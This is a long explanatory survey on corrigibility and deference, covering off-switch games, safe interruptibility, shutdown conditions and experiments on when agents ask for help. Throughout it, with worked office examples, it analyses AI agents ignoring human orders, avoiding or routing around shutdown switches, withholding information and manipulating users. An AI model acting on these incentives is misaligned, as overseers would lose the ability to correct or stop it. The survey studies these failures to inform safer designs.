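Their result amounts to a simple comparison. Waiting beats acting when

(1 − p) · r₋ · H > p · (1 − r₊) · G.

The left side is the harm the human would stop, and the right side is the benefit the human would block by mistake.

Suppose the office manager judges both good and bad folder moves correctly 90% of the time. If the agent estimates a 0.2 chance of harm, the left side is 5.4 and the right side is 0.8, so it waits. If it estimates a 0.001 chance, the left side is 0.027 and the right side is about 1, so it acts alone even if asking takes no time or effort. At that estimate, it would wait only for a manager who wrongly blocked fewer than about 3 good moves in 1,000.

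People probably make more mistakes when little is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and π′ measures how sharply the human's approval rises with U. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's decisions track U. The second is what it would lose if the human overruled it at random.

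Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, turn this into an exact threshold. The robot waits if and only if

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

For example, if μ is 2, β is 2 and σ is 4, the threshold is 4 and the robot waits. If σ falls to 2, the threshold falls to 1 and the robot acts. Halving the robot's uncertainty cuts the range of expected values over which it waits by three quarters. The formula gives the same result whether the robot became more certain because of good evidence or bad calibration.

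Some learning methods discard all uncertainty. In the game that Benavoli and colleagues study, the human first sends the robot a set of preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The robot uses them to estimate what the human wants, then decides whether to act, do nothing or defer. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot with no uncertainty never defers to a human who makes errors. If communication carries a penalty, it doesn't defer even to a perfectly rational human.

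Benavoli and colleagues then ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy preferences. A robot that kept only its single most probable estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. With so little reliable data, many of its estimates were presumably wrong, but it had no way to take that into account. Robots with even a rough measure of uncertainty made better decisions about when to defer.

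### Orders that the robot cannot explain

A robot that learns from a person may also come to rely on them less. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, consider a human who gives an order at every step, which the robot can follow or ignore. The robot treats each order as evidence about what the human wants. Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot obeys every order if and only if the human always gives the best order. With any other human, it obeys less and less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are right.

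This works only if the robot can represent what the human cares about. In the model, the human's preferences are a weighted sum of features, and the robot has to learn the weights. Milli and colleagues find that a robot whose model lacks one of the features obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes extra, irrelevant features obeys more. Ryan Carey's critique of the off-switch game also depends on a misspecified robot.

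Suppose the agent in the file store describes folders by name, size and age. It has just archived a dozen folders with similar names and the same size and age as the invoices folder, but the bookkeeper orders it to leave the invoices folder where it is. No set of weights on those three features makes leaving that folder in place the best choice, so the agent treats the order as a mistake and archives the folder, even though the order may have been the only evidence of the billing program it would ever get.

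Milli and colleagues suggest a partial remedy. A robot that acts on whichever preferences make the human's orders most likely should nearly always obey the first order it gets. If it is inclined to disobey that order, it can infer that its model lacks a feature and become more obedient. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

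### Repeated jobs and the price of asking

The original game lasts one round, and the robot loses nothing by asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) describes later work that found that the result depends on penalty-free feedback and that repeating the game can create new reasons to avoid shutdown.

Suppose the tidying agent has 50 jobs to propose, and the manager responds to the first by telling it to shut down. If that were the only job, the agent would comply, because the job is evidently harmful and there is nothing else to do. But some of the other 49 jobs are probably worth doing, so an agent that maximizes expected value will drop the first job, stay on despite the order, and propose the second.

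The designers can fix this by giving the manager a third answer, "don't do that, but stay on". If a rational manager still chooses shutdown, they must think none of the jobs is worth doing, so the agent has no reason to stay on.

Human error is harder to fix. A manager can judge a single folder move but would struggle to judge a plan of 500 moves that includes instructions for handling failures. The less reliable the manager's judgment is, the less reason the agent has to accept it. The agent could get more accurate answers by asking about each move separately, but if each question reduces the payoff by 0.1, 500 questions reduce it by 50. If the agent estimates that each move has a 0.001 chance of causing a harm of 30, perfect answers would prevent only 15 in expected harm. The agent therefore makes most moves without asking and saves its questions for the ones it is unsure about.

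In the original game, an agent like this would count as bypassing the human, but the manager can still switch it off. Most people would probably prefer it to an assistant that asks before every small step. If the agent is well calibrated, it asks before making dangerous moves, and if it isn't, the manager may still notice one in time to stop it.

The second defence can also fail if the agent is free to decide whether to comply. Suppose the manager who is right 90% of the time presses stop during a move that the agent thinks has a 0.1% chance of causing harm. The press raises the agent's estimate only to about 0.9%, because the manager is much more likely to have made a mistake. Finishing the move is still worth about 9.6, so the agent continues. An agent that started with a 20% estimate would raise it to 69% and stop. An unprompted interruption can therefore depend on the agent's doubt just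 as much as a help request does.

Another limit, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention, is that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision. A robot with another source of information might disable its switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide whether to act.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

In the games so far, the human knows everything relevant. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that even an AI that shares the goals of a perfectly rational human should sometimes act without asking.

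Their main example is the File Deletion Game. A user wants to delete some files with an AI's help. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The AI's code for the job is equally likely to be legacy code that works only on 1.0 or modern code that works only on 2.0, and only the AI knows which. If nobody runs the code, the payoff is 0. Otherwise, it is as follows.

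| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the user has to decide without knowing what kind of code it is. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so the user refuses. On version 2.0, it is worth +2 on average, so the user agrees. The four cases are equally likely, which gives an expected payoff of

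(0 + 0 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.

The pair can do better if the AI runs legacy code immediately and waits only when it has modern code. The user still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the expected payoff is

(3 − 1 + 0 + 5) / 4 = 7/4.

Garber and colleagues prove that this is the best the pair can do. The AI runs the legacy code knowing it has a 50% chance of failing. It doesn't ask first because the user would block the code on version 1.0, where it works, and allow it on version 2.0, where it doesn't. So an AI that acts without asking isn't necessarily overconfident, since it may have good reason to think that the person can't see what matters.

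If the AI could tell the user which kind of code it had, it could wait every time. The user would run only code that works, for an expected payoff of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an AI that can pass on everything it has observed loses nothing by always deferring. The same is true if the human already knows everything the AI knows. But an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to ask.

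Garber and colleagues show that, between these extremes, an AI can defer less as the human learns more. In a variant of the game, the operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is equally likely to be type A or type B.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the AI to ask before running either type of code, and for the user to agree only to version 2.0. The expected payoff is 1. If the user can see the whole number, the AI should run type A code without asking and ask only about type B, for an expected payoff of 4/3. A user who knows that the AI asks only about type B can refuse version 1.0, where type B code would do serious damage, and agree to the other two. If the AI asked about both types,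 the user couldn't tell them apart, and the expected payoff would be only 7/6.

The AI's decision to wait therefore also gives the human information about what the AI has seen. If the AI has few other ways to share this information, it may do best to wait only when the human's knowledge is most useful. Better communication can change which cases those are. Garber and colleagues construct games in which letting the AI send one extra message makes it switch from always waiting to almost never waiting.

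This is only part of the explanation, since some of the same effects appear when the human draws no conclusions from being asked. More generally, new information lets the robot and the human take the action in new combinations of cases, and the best combination may involve more or less waiting.

The AI waits less only when this gives the human a higher payoff, but Garber and colleagues argue that it could still do harm by avoiding shutdown, because the payoff function it maximizes may leave out some of what the human wants. They leave open how often situations like their examples come up in practice.

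### Two robots and one overseer

Agents that would each wait if alone may not wait when they work side by side. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, a firm has two advertising campaigns, each run by a separate agent, and one marketing manager who can stop either campaign. If both run, they split the budget, and the total value is 0.4 times the value of the first plus 0.6 times the value of the second. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's −0.48, with a standard deviation of 1. The manager knows the true values but sometimes makes mistakes, with β equal to 1.

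By the threshold above, an agent on its own waits if its expected value is between −0.5 and 0.5, so each of these agents would narrowly choose to wait. Alone, the first agent expects 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from acting. But if the second agent is also waiting, the first expects 0.39 from waiting and 0.41 from acting, so it acts. The second then expects 0.03 from waiting and 0.10 from acting, so it acts too. Both agents bypassing the manager is the only stable outcome in which neither randomizes, although each would expect a better result if both waited.

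Each agent expects the other campaign to lose money. If it waits, the manager might run only that campaign. The agent can prevent this by launching its own.

Agrawal and colleagues also find a condition under which this doesn't happen. If the value of the agents' actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that would wait alone also wait together, however many there are. But a small departure from this can change an agent's decision. Suppose one of two agents expects 0.4 from its own action, and both acting brings a bonus of 0.15. If it expects the other agent to act, its own action is worth 0.55 to it, which is above the threshold, so it acts without waiting.

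## Interruptions that do not depend on the agent's doubt

In the off-switch game, the human can press the switch only if the robot chooses to wait, and the robot waits because it is unsure what the human wants. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot that is unsure what the human wants and ignores the switch anyway. (A corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.)

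The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. The number θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. A robot with this formula listens to the human to find out θ. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error and the robot's formula is 2 + 52θ. The faulty robot calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the human orders.

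The faulty robot still doesn't know θ, and the probabilities it gives to the two values are correct. Its doubt has no effect because it rates the risky action higher under both values. An order to take the safe action doesn't change its choice, since it assumes that humans occasionally give orders at random. The same fault would occur in the file store if a programmer entered the penalty for breaking a billing program as a bonus. The agent would then archive all the folders, even if it were very unsure which ones the billing program reads.

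Even if the human gives the best possible orders, the game has four outcomes.

| Robot's formula | θ | Probability | Value to the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.45 | 2 |
| Correct | 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Faulty | 0 | 0.05 | 2 |
| Faulty | 1 | 0.05 | −50 |

The last row alone takes 2.5 off the expected value, which comes to −1.05. The human would do better without the robot.

### Adding a switch

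Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the robot has chosen the risky action but before it takes effect. If the robot can decide whether to obey, it still continues, because by the faulty formula shutting down is worth 0 and continuing is worth at least 2.

Now suppose that the designers hard-code the robot to shut down when told to. The human can order the safe action first, and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. A correct robot obeys the first order and earns 1. A faulty robot ignores the first order but can't ignore the second, and earns 0. The expected value is

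0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The human doesn't need to know in advance which robot they have. A human who also allows the risky action whenever θ is 0 can raise the expected value to 1.45.

This gain disappears if the robot can reach the same result by a route that avoids the switch. The faulty robot expects the human to press the switch only by mistake, and even a small chance of a mistake is reason enough to take a route that has no drawback. The loss of 50 in 5% of cases then returns and makes the game a losing one again.

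Carey considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is 100, the correct robot also heads for the switch, and the human gets nothing from either robot. A subtler method, utility indifference, makes the reward for shutting down exactly what the robot would have expected from continuing, so it has no reason to seek or avoid the switch. In a simple version, a difference of 0.01 can decide the outcome. If the detour lowers the robot's reward by 0.01, the robot stays on the route with the switch and the human can stop it. If the detour earns an extra 0.01, perhaps because the robot can reuse the switch's parts, the robot takes the detour and the human can lose 50.

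Carey prefers a small shutdown module that engineers can check rigorously and that overrides everything else the robot does. The rest of the robot should have a slight incentive to keep the module and none to remove it, even if the robot's reward formula is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one.

### An agent with nothing left to learn

Designers could instead make the robot unsure about more things, including the sign in its formula, and let it learn the truth from people. Eliezer Yudkowsky's Arbital essay *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that the resulting deference doesn't last. An AI that defers because people know more about its goal can do better by watching them to learn what they know and then acting alone. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer. An AI that foresees this may resist shutdown before it has finished learning,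 so that it can act on its conclusions later.

This would matter less if the AI always learned the right goal, but learning can also make an agent certain of something false. Suppose the tidying agent watches the office manager decide whether to archive each of 100 folders. It considers two explanations, that the manager archives old folders or that the manager archives large ones. In fact, the manager archives the folders of clients who have left. Age happens to predict 70 of the 100 decisions and size predicts 60. If the agent assumes that the manager breaks their own rule 10% of the time, the odds in favor of age become

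(0.9^70 × 0.1^30) / (0.9^60 × 0.1^40) = 9^10,

or about 3.5 billion to 1. The agent is now practically certain of a rule that gets three folders in ten wrong. If the manager objects to a particular move, it treats the objection as a lapse. In a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a co-author gives the example of an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When they ask for chocolate, it might conclude that they are embarrassed by their plain tastes.

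Yudkowsky also considers giving the AI a doubt that no observation could resolve. But if people's behavior reveals nothing about the answer, the AI has no reason to defer to them. It will choose whatever does best on average across the possibilities. For example, an AI that can never find out whether it should make paperclips or staples might fill half the universe with each.

The agent's doubt can also be about an irrelevant detail. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. The AI is unsure about the color, but not about whether people want the paperclips.

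The tidying agent could notice that its model fits badly, since the manager broke the supposed rule 30 times instead of the expected 10. Milli and colleagues proposed a similar check, in which a robot follows orders for a while and then acts on its own only if its model would have predicted those orders. Carey found that this check can miss an error when the robot mistakes two different actions for one. Suppose the agent records archiving a folder as the same action whether or not a shortcut is left behind, and the manager always leaves one. The agent predicts every decision, passes the check, and then archives thousands of folders without shortcuts.

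### Interruptions as a policy imposed on the agent

A hard-coded switch also has to keep working while the agent learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and whenever it rains on the robot, a human shuts it down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. An attempt to fetch a box is worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors because it treats the interruptions as part of its task. Another agent might learn from interruptions to disable its stop button.

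Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's own policy. The designers write an interruption policy, such as stopping all movement or stepping back from a cliff. At each step, the agent follows the mixture

p · I · (interruption policy) + (1 − p · I) · (its own policy),

where I is 1 if the human has pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that a press takes effect. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, its own policy approaches the one that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

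Whether an agent meets this definition depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that keep an estimate Q(s, a) of the future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each step, the agent moves the estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, the action taken next)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, and γ is the weight on later rewards. Q-learning uses the best action available in s′, even if the human forces a different one. Sarsa uses the action taken next, so a forced action lowers its estimate.

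Suppose γ is 0.5 and an agent can earn 0.9 a step in one room, for a total value of 1.8. It can also earn 1 a step by moving to a second room, for a total of 2, but an interruption there forces it to take an action that earns 0. If the human interrupts it at least half the time, the value of moving falls to 1.75 or less. A Sarsa agent learns this lower value and stays in the first room, where nobody interrupts it. A Q-learning agent still values moving at 2, so it moves.

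Q-learning therefore passes as it stands, but Sarsa needs a small change. It has to update its estimate using an action drawn from its own policy instead of the one the human forced.

The proof requires some button presses to fail. If the human stops the agent every time it reaches a certain place, the agent may never learn what it could do there, so p has to start below 1 and rise towards 1. On one schedule from the proof, with the constants set to 1, a press fails one time in ten after the agent has visited a place 100 times, and one time in a hundred after 10,000 visits. A designer can make failures rarer from the start, but the agent then learns more slowly.

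*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to other algorithms. Those that search for the policy that earns the most total reward, such as evolution strategies, have an incentive both to avoid places where the human might intervene and to find behavior that doesn't trigger an intervention. Ignoring interruptions has a side effect. A robot that learns as if it could always carry out its chosen actions has no incentive to avoid damaging its own arm, because it doesn't consider that a broken arm will prevent those actions.

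### Where safe interruptibility stops

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have given the agent a correct reward function, which Carey's faulty robot doesn't have. If that robot learned by Q-learning and played the game many times, it would keep choosing the risky action however often the human stopped it, because the algorithm prevents it from treating interruptions as evidence about its reward. The human would have to stop it every time until someone corrected the reward function.

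The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other, which rules out the traps that Kosoy's work was about. They don't cover an agent that permanently deletes the office's only copy of a contract, for example. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result for an ideal agent in environments that may have traps, but they measure the agent's performance from wherever it has ended up, so damage already done doesn't count.

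An agent that is indifferent to interruptions may not protect the switch. The tidying agent might delete an unfamiliar program to free up space, even though the manager needs that program to stop the agent. Carey and Everitt note that agents built on utility indifference may likewise fail to preserve equipment that only matters during a shutdown, and may create other agents that don't obey shutdown orders.

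Sometimes an agent should plan for an interruption. If the office shuts the agent down at 2 a.m. every night, the agent shouldn't start moving the accounts at 1:55, but it might if it acts as though nobody will interrupt it again. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions may need a completely different solution.

### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt ask what would have to be true for a shutdown order to protect the human. They start with an obedient agent and a vigilant human, who orders a shutdown whenever stopping looks better than continuing. Obedience also covers any agents the first one has created.

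These two conditions leave a loophole, because an agent can make stopping it harmful. Suppose the tidying agent deletes the original files before it has finished writing the copies. Letting it finish would do harm worth −20, but stopping it halfway would do harm worth −30. A vigilant manager lets it finish, and the office still loses 20. Carey and Everitt therefore add caution, which requires that

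E[U if the agent shuts down] ≥ 0.

They prove that an agent meeting all three conditions is beneficial, meaning that its expected value to the human is at least 0. If continuing looks worse than stopping, the vigilant human orders a shutdown and the obedient agent complies, so the human gets the value of shutdown. Otherwise, the human can expect at least that value. The average is therefore at least the average value of shutdown, which the caution condition requires to be at least 0.

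Carey and Everitt admit that this requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. Carey's game gives an idea of how much a lapse matters. If the robot has a hard-coded switch but the human fails to press it in a fraction f of the cases that call for it, the expected value is

0.9 − 2.4f.

The game becomes a losing one when the human misses more than three in eight presses. If the worst outcome were −5,000 instead of −50, missing about one in 280 would make it a losing game.

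An agent could do without supervision if it shut down by itself whenever the human would want it to. Carey and Everitt call this shutdown alignment, and show that it can benefit the human without giving them any control. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what the user asks. The result is good because the chatbot has worked out what the user really wants. But if the user's preferences change and they want the chatbot to obey, it still does the opposite of what they ask.

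Carey and Everitt prove that as long as the human stays vigilant, an obedient agent never leaves them worse off than shutting it down would, even if their values change. Because this guarantee depends on the human as well as the agent, replacing an attentive manager with a distracted one can remove it without any change to the software.

Carey and Everitt also propose building such agents by maximizing reward subject to all three conditions. To apply this method directly, designers would need the human's true utility function, because vigilance and caution are defined in terms of it. Designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximize it and would have little need for the switch.

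### What a watcher cannot see

A person who constantly watches an agent can still miss a disaster that builds up gradually. Cohen and Hutter would trust a mentor not to cause such a disaster, because it would take a sequence of actions too complex to carry out by accident, but they would not necessarily trust the mentor to recognize one.

Suppose ten actions in a row would erase the office's backups, and each is one of 20 ordinary options at that step. A manager choosing among those options at random would pick the full sequence about once in 10 trillion attempts. An agent rewarded for freeing disk space might find it deliberately, because erasing backups frees a lot of space. To stop the agent, the manager would have to recognize that a series of ordinary-looking actions was leading to the loss of the backups. A manager who would almost certainly do the job safely could therefore be of little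 use in supervising the agent.

Asking can help here even if the manager never learns of the danger. If the agent hands one of the ten steps to the manager, the manager will probably choose one of the 19 other options, which breaks the sequence. One handover may not be enough, because the agent might find another way to erase the backups.

This works only if the manager chooses the action. If the agent proposes an action and asks for approval, as in the off-switch game, the manager has to judge the proposal, as a watcher does. For example, if the agent that moved salary records into the Finance folder asks whether it may open the folder to all staff, the manager may well agree, since half the office has requested access. If it instead asks what to do about those requests, the manager might copy the few files that people need into a shared folder, which would keep the salary records private.

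The agent can also use a request to tell the manager something that doesn't appear on the screen. In the same example, it could mention that it moved the salary records into the folder an hour ago. Or suppose the manager tells the agent to archive the old Henderson project, and the agent finds two. It is only 55% confident that the first is the right one. If it goes ahead, the manager sees a folder called Henderson moving to the archive, which is what they asked for. The manager will learn of the agent's doubt in time to prevent a mistake only if the agent asks.

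The agent still has to recognize that something is wrong, and ten familiar actions may give it no reason for doubt. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent could still avoid losing the backups, because their loss would be a new event even if the actions leading to it were ordinary. But if the agent gives too little weight to a world-model in which losing them is disastrous, and the manager doesn't see where the actions are leading, neither a request for help nor an interruption will prevent the loss.

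### Ranking deference above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes making an agent wait for the human whether or not it has doubts. The agent has five separate objectives, weighted to put safety ahead of the task. The weights below are invented but meet Nayebi's conditions for a task whose value lies between −30 and 30.

| Objective | Possible scores | Weight |
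|---|---|---|
| Wait for the human's decision | −1 or 1 | 123 |
| Leave the off switch as usable as before | −1 to 0 | 63 |
| Say only true things | −1 or 1 | 62 |
| Avoid closing off other options | −1 to 0 | 61 |
| Do the task well | −30 to 30 | 1 |

Acting without waiting lowers the first score from 1 to −1, a loss of 246. The last three objectives can offset at most 124 + 61 + 60 = 245 of that loss. The second can't offset any of it, because waiting already leaves the switch as it was. The agent therefore waits whenever it can, no matter how confident it is or how unreliable it thinks the human is.

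This deals with Carey's sign error if the error is in the task objective. The faulty robot would still expect the risky action to be worth 54, but it would wait, and the human could stop it. A sign error in the first objective would instead make the robot avoid waiting, almost regardless of what it had to give up.

Nayebi also allows for learned objectives that are slightly wrong, and proves that in a single round the probability of a failure grows at most in proportion to the error. But this error is the largest across all possible situations, not the average that designers can measure on test cases, so a learned measure of deference could do well in every test and still fail in an unfamiliar situation.

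The guarantee for many rounds is much weaker. It requires three safety margins to be larger than

2 · B_max · γ / (1 − γ),

where B_max is the sum of the first four weights plus the largest possible contribution from the task. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, while B_max is always more than four times that weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9, so the agent must value a reward one step away at less than a ninth of an immediate one. With γ that low, the bound on the probability of failure over ten rounds multiplies the error by more than 400 million. In practice, the theorem says almost nothing about an agent that plans ahead.

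The human also has to make good decisions. Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the single-round conditions for corrigibility and still leave the human worse off on average. Nayebi's proof that the five objectives benefit the human assumes Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution.

The agent also doesn't have to give the human the information they need. The third objective penalizes false statements but not silence. The agent chooses what to mention based partly on the task objective, and if that contains a sign error, the agent has a reason to leave out whatever would make the human refuse. Nayebi answers that the fourth objective penalizes true but misleading statements that lead to irreversible outcomes, but that would help only if the agent can tell which outcomes are irreversible.

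An agent that always waits also sends many more requests. In the worked example from the start, it would ask about all 1,000 actions instead of 61. If the human got tired from so many requests and caught only half of the 20 harmful actions, 10 would get through, compared with 6 when the agent asked selectively and the human also watched. *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile* describes a household robot that asks permission before picking up a mug, rinsing a plate or touching a cushion, and calls it practically useless.

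Nayebi's claims about practical use have become more modest. In the 2025 version, Nayebi calls the design the first implementable framework for corrigibility and suggests ways to measure each objective in a language model, such as using the probability that the model stops writing as a signal of deference. In the version published in 2026, Nayebi calls the design a complete formal solution in the off-switch game but says it isn't ready to use with current language models.

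*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes an agent that doesn't have to wait before every action. The agent predicts the reward it would get if it could block a correction without penalty, and receives a reward based on that prediction when it accepts the correction. It should then have nothing to gain from resisting, even if its goal is wrong. But someone still has to notice the error and send the correction.

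## Experiments on whether agents ask before they err

Researchers can check whether an agent notices its own errors by comparing its requests for help with its mistakes, using two main measures. Recall is the share of its errors, or of the gaps in its knowledge, that the agent asks about. Precision is the share of its requests that are useful. In the invented month at the file store, the agent asked about 12 of 20 harmful actions and sent 61 requests in all, so its recall was 60% and its precision about 20%. The two measures have to be read together, because an agent can reach 100% recall by asking about everything.

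### An agent that learned the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a well-known confident error. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was at the far right. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent often missed it and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to move right, which had always earned the same reward as getting the coin.

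In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let this agent ask a mentor for help. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, which chose the action whenever the first agent asked. The researchers tested each signal for when to ask on 1,000 levels. They plotted how often the agent got the coin against how often it asked, but did not score whether each request was needed.

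The first five signals came from the probabilities that the agent assigns to its possible actions. For example, the agent might ask when its highest probability falls below a threshold. Trinh and colleagues took the thresholds from the training levels, so an agent set to the 20th percentile asks when it is less sure than it was in 80% of its training steps.

With any of these signals, the agent got the coin more often than it did alone, even if it asked very rarely. But it rarely asked when it came to the coin in the middle of a level, and most often asked at the far right wall, after it had missed the coin.

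Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector, which flags inputs that look unlike the training data. It barely beat the first five signals when it used the raw image, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better with the agent's latent representation, the internal summary of the screen that the agent uses to pick its actions. Yet an agent that asked for help at random steps did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the first five signals, probably because some requests brought in the mentor before the agent passed the coin.

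To find out what was missing, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies to decide when to ask, using the test levels and the mentor, which a real agent wouldn't have in advance. The policy that saw the screen asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The policy that saw only the agent's latent representation asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where the coin often was.

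Their explanation is that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. Moving right earned the full reward in training, so the agent never needed to tell a coin from the background. If so, no threshold on the agent's doubt could make it ask about the coin, because the coin has no effect on its doubt. The coin is an unknown unknown for the agent, though a person watching the screen would see the agent jump over it.

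In the 2021 paper, the error became less likely when some of the training levels had randomly placed coins. Such training addresses the cause of the error, but designers can use it only if they know which feature to vary.

### Nineteen environments and no best signal

CoinRun is one game, and the agents all learned with one algorithm. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, tested the problem more widely with YRC-Bench, a benchmark of 19 environments that include grid mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. In each, a novice agent that has mastered its training tasks faces unfamiliar ones, and an expert can take over at any step. The score for a step is

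R − α · R̄

if the expert acts, and R if the novice does. Here R is the reward for the action, R̄ is the expert's average reward per action, and α is the price of help, from 0 to 1. When α is 1, an agent that always hands over earns about nothing.

Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods over a range of penalties for asking for help, and no method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a well-chosen rate, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Signals based on the novice's confidence significantly outperformed the anomaly detector in 10 environments, although the detector had looked better in CoinRun. A signal's success in one setting is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another.

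Choosing a threshold is also difficult because the designers can't practice on the unfamiliar tasks. Danesh and colleagues simulated the situation by training a weaker copy of the novice on a few tasks and having the full novice act as the expert. They kept the threshold that worked best for this pair. Methods tuned this way came first in 14 of the 19 environments. However, the simulation requires some knowledge of how badly the novice will do on the new tasks, and the researchers left out environments where they couldn't build a suitable weak copy.

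Danesh and colleagues also trained policies directly on the new tasks with the real expert, as in the CoinRun study. These policies did substantially better than the ordinary methods in 10 environments, so a simple threshold missed some of what could be learned about when to ask. In 15 environments, the policies did better with the raw observations than with the novice's internal state alone. Danesh and colleagues suggest that an agent trained only to work alone learns little usable information about when it needs help.

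### Conformal prediction

None of these thresholds sets a limit on how often the agent will fail, but conformal prediction, a statistical method, can. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in KnowNo, a system in which a language model plans a robot's actions. For example, a user might tell the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. KnowNo decides whether to ask as follows.

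1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The system has the model choose among the five and records the probability it gives to each.
3. Before deployment, people mark the correct option in N example situations. Each example gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
4. The designers choose ε, the failure rate they will accept. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. This score is q.
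5. In a new situation, the system keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks.

Suppose the office manager marks nine examples for the tidying agent, with these invented scores:

0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.85

If ε is 0.2, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so q is 0.60 and the agent keeps any option with a probability of at least 0.40. If it gives the two Henderson projects probabilities of 0.55 and 0.41, it keeps both and asks which to archive. If it gives them 0.70 and 0.25, it keeps only the first and archives it without asking.

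The agent will succeed in at least 80% of cases if new situations come from the same source as the examples. A new score is then equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when ranked with the nine example scores, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest example score. In those cases, the agent keeps the correct option, and either has no other option left or asks and gets the right answer.

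This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which had an odd bias toward options D and E, the plans still met the target success rate. But the system asked for help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% with PaLM 2, a better model.

KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials with a robot in an office kitchen, where the target success rate was 85%. With this help, the robot's plan was right in 87% of trials, up from 62% without it. The robot completed the task in only 76% of trials because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. In every 100 trials, the requests fixed about 25 of the 38 wrong plans. At least 29 of the 67 requests were needless, because the robot's first choice was wrong in only 38 cases. A simpler method that added up the model's raw probabilities had to ask for help in 81% of trials to get the same result.

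In a longer task, each action changes what the robot faces next, so the steps are not independent. Ren and colleagues therefore score a sequence by the lowest probability the model gives any correct step in it. With this method, a robot arm sorting food planned correctly in 76% of trials instead of 41%, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of them.

### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the new situation resembling the examples. Suppose the manager's nine examples all came from the sales team's folders, and the agent moves on to the accounts department, where software reads half of the folders. For each folder that software reads, the agent gives 0.97 to archiving it and 0.02 to leaving it alone. Only archiving passes the threshold of 0.40, so the agent acts without asking. It is wrong at least half the time, well above the guaranteed maximum of 20%.

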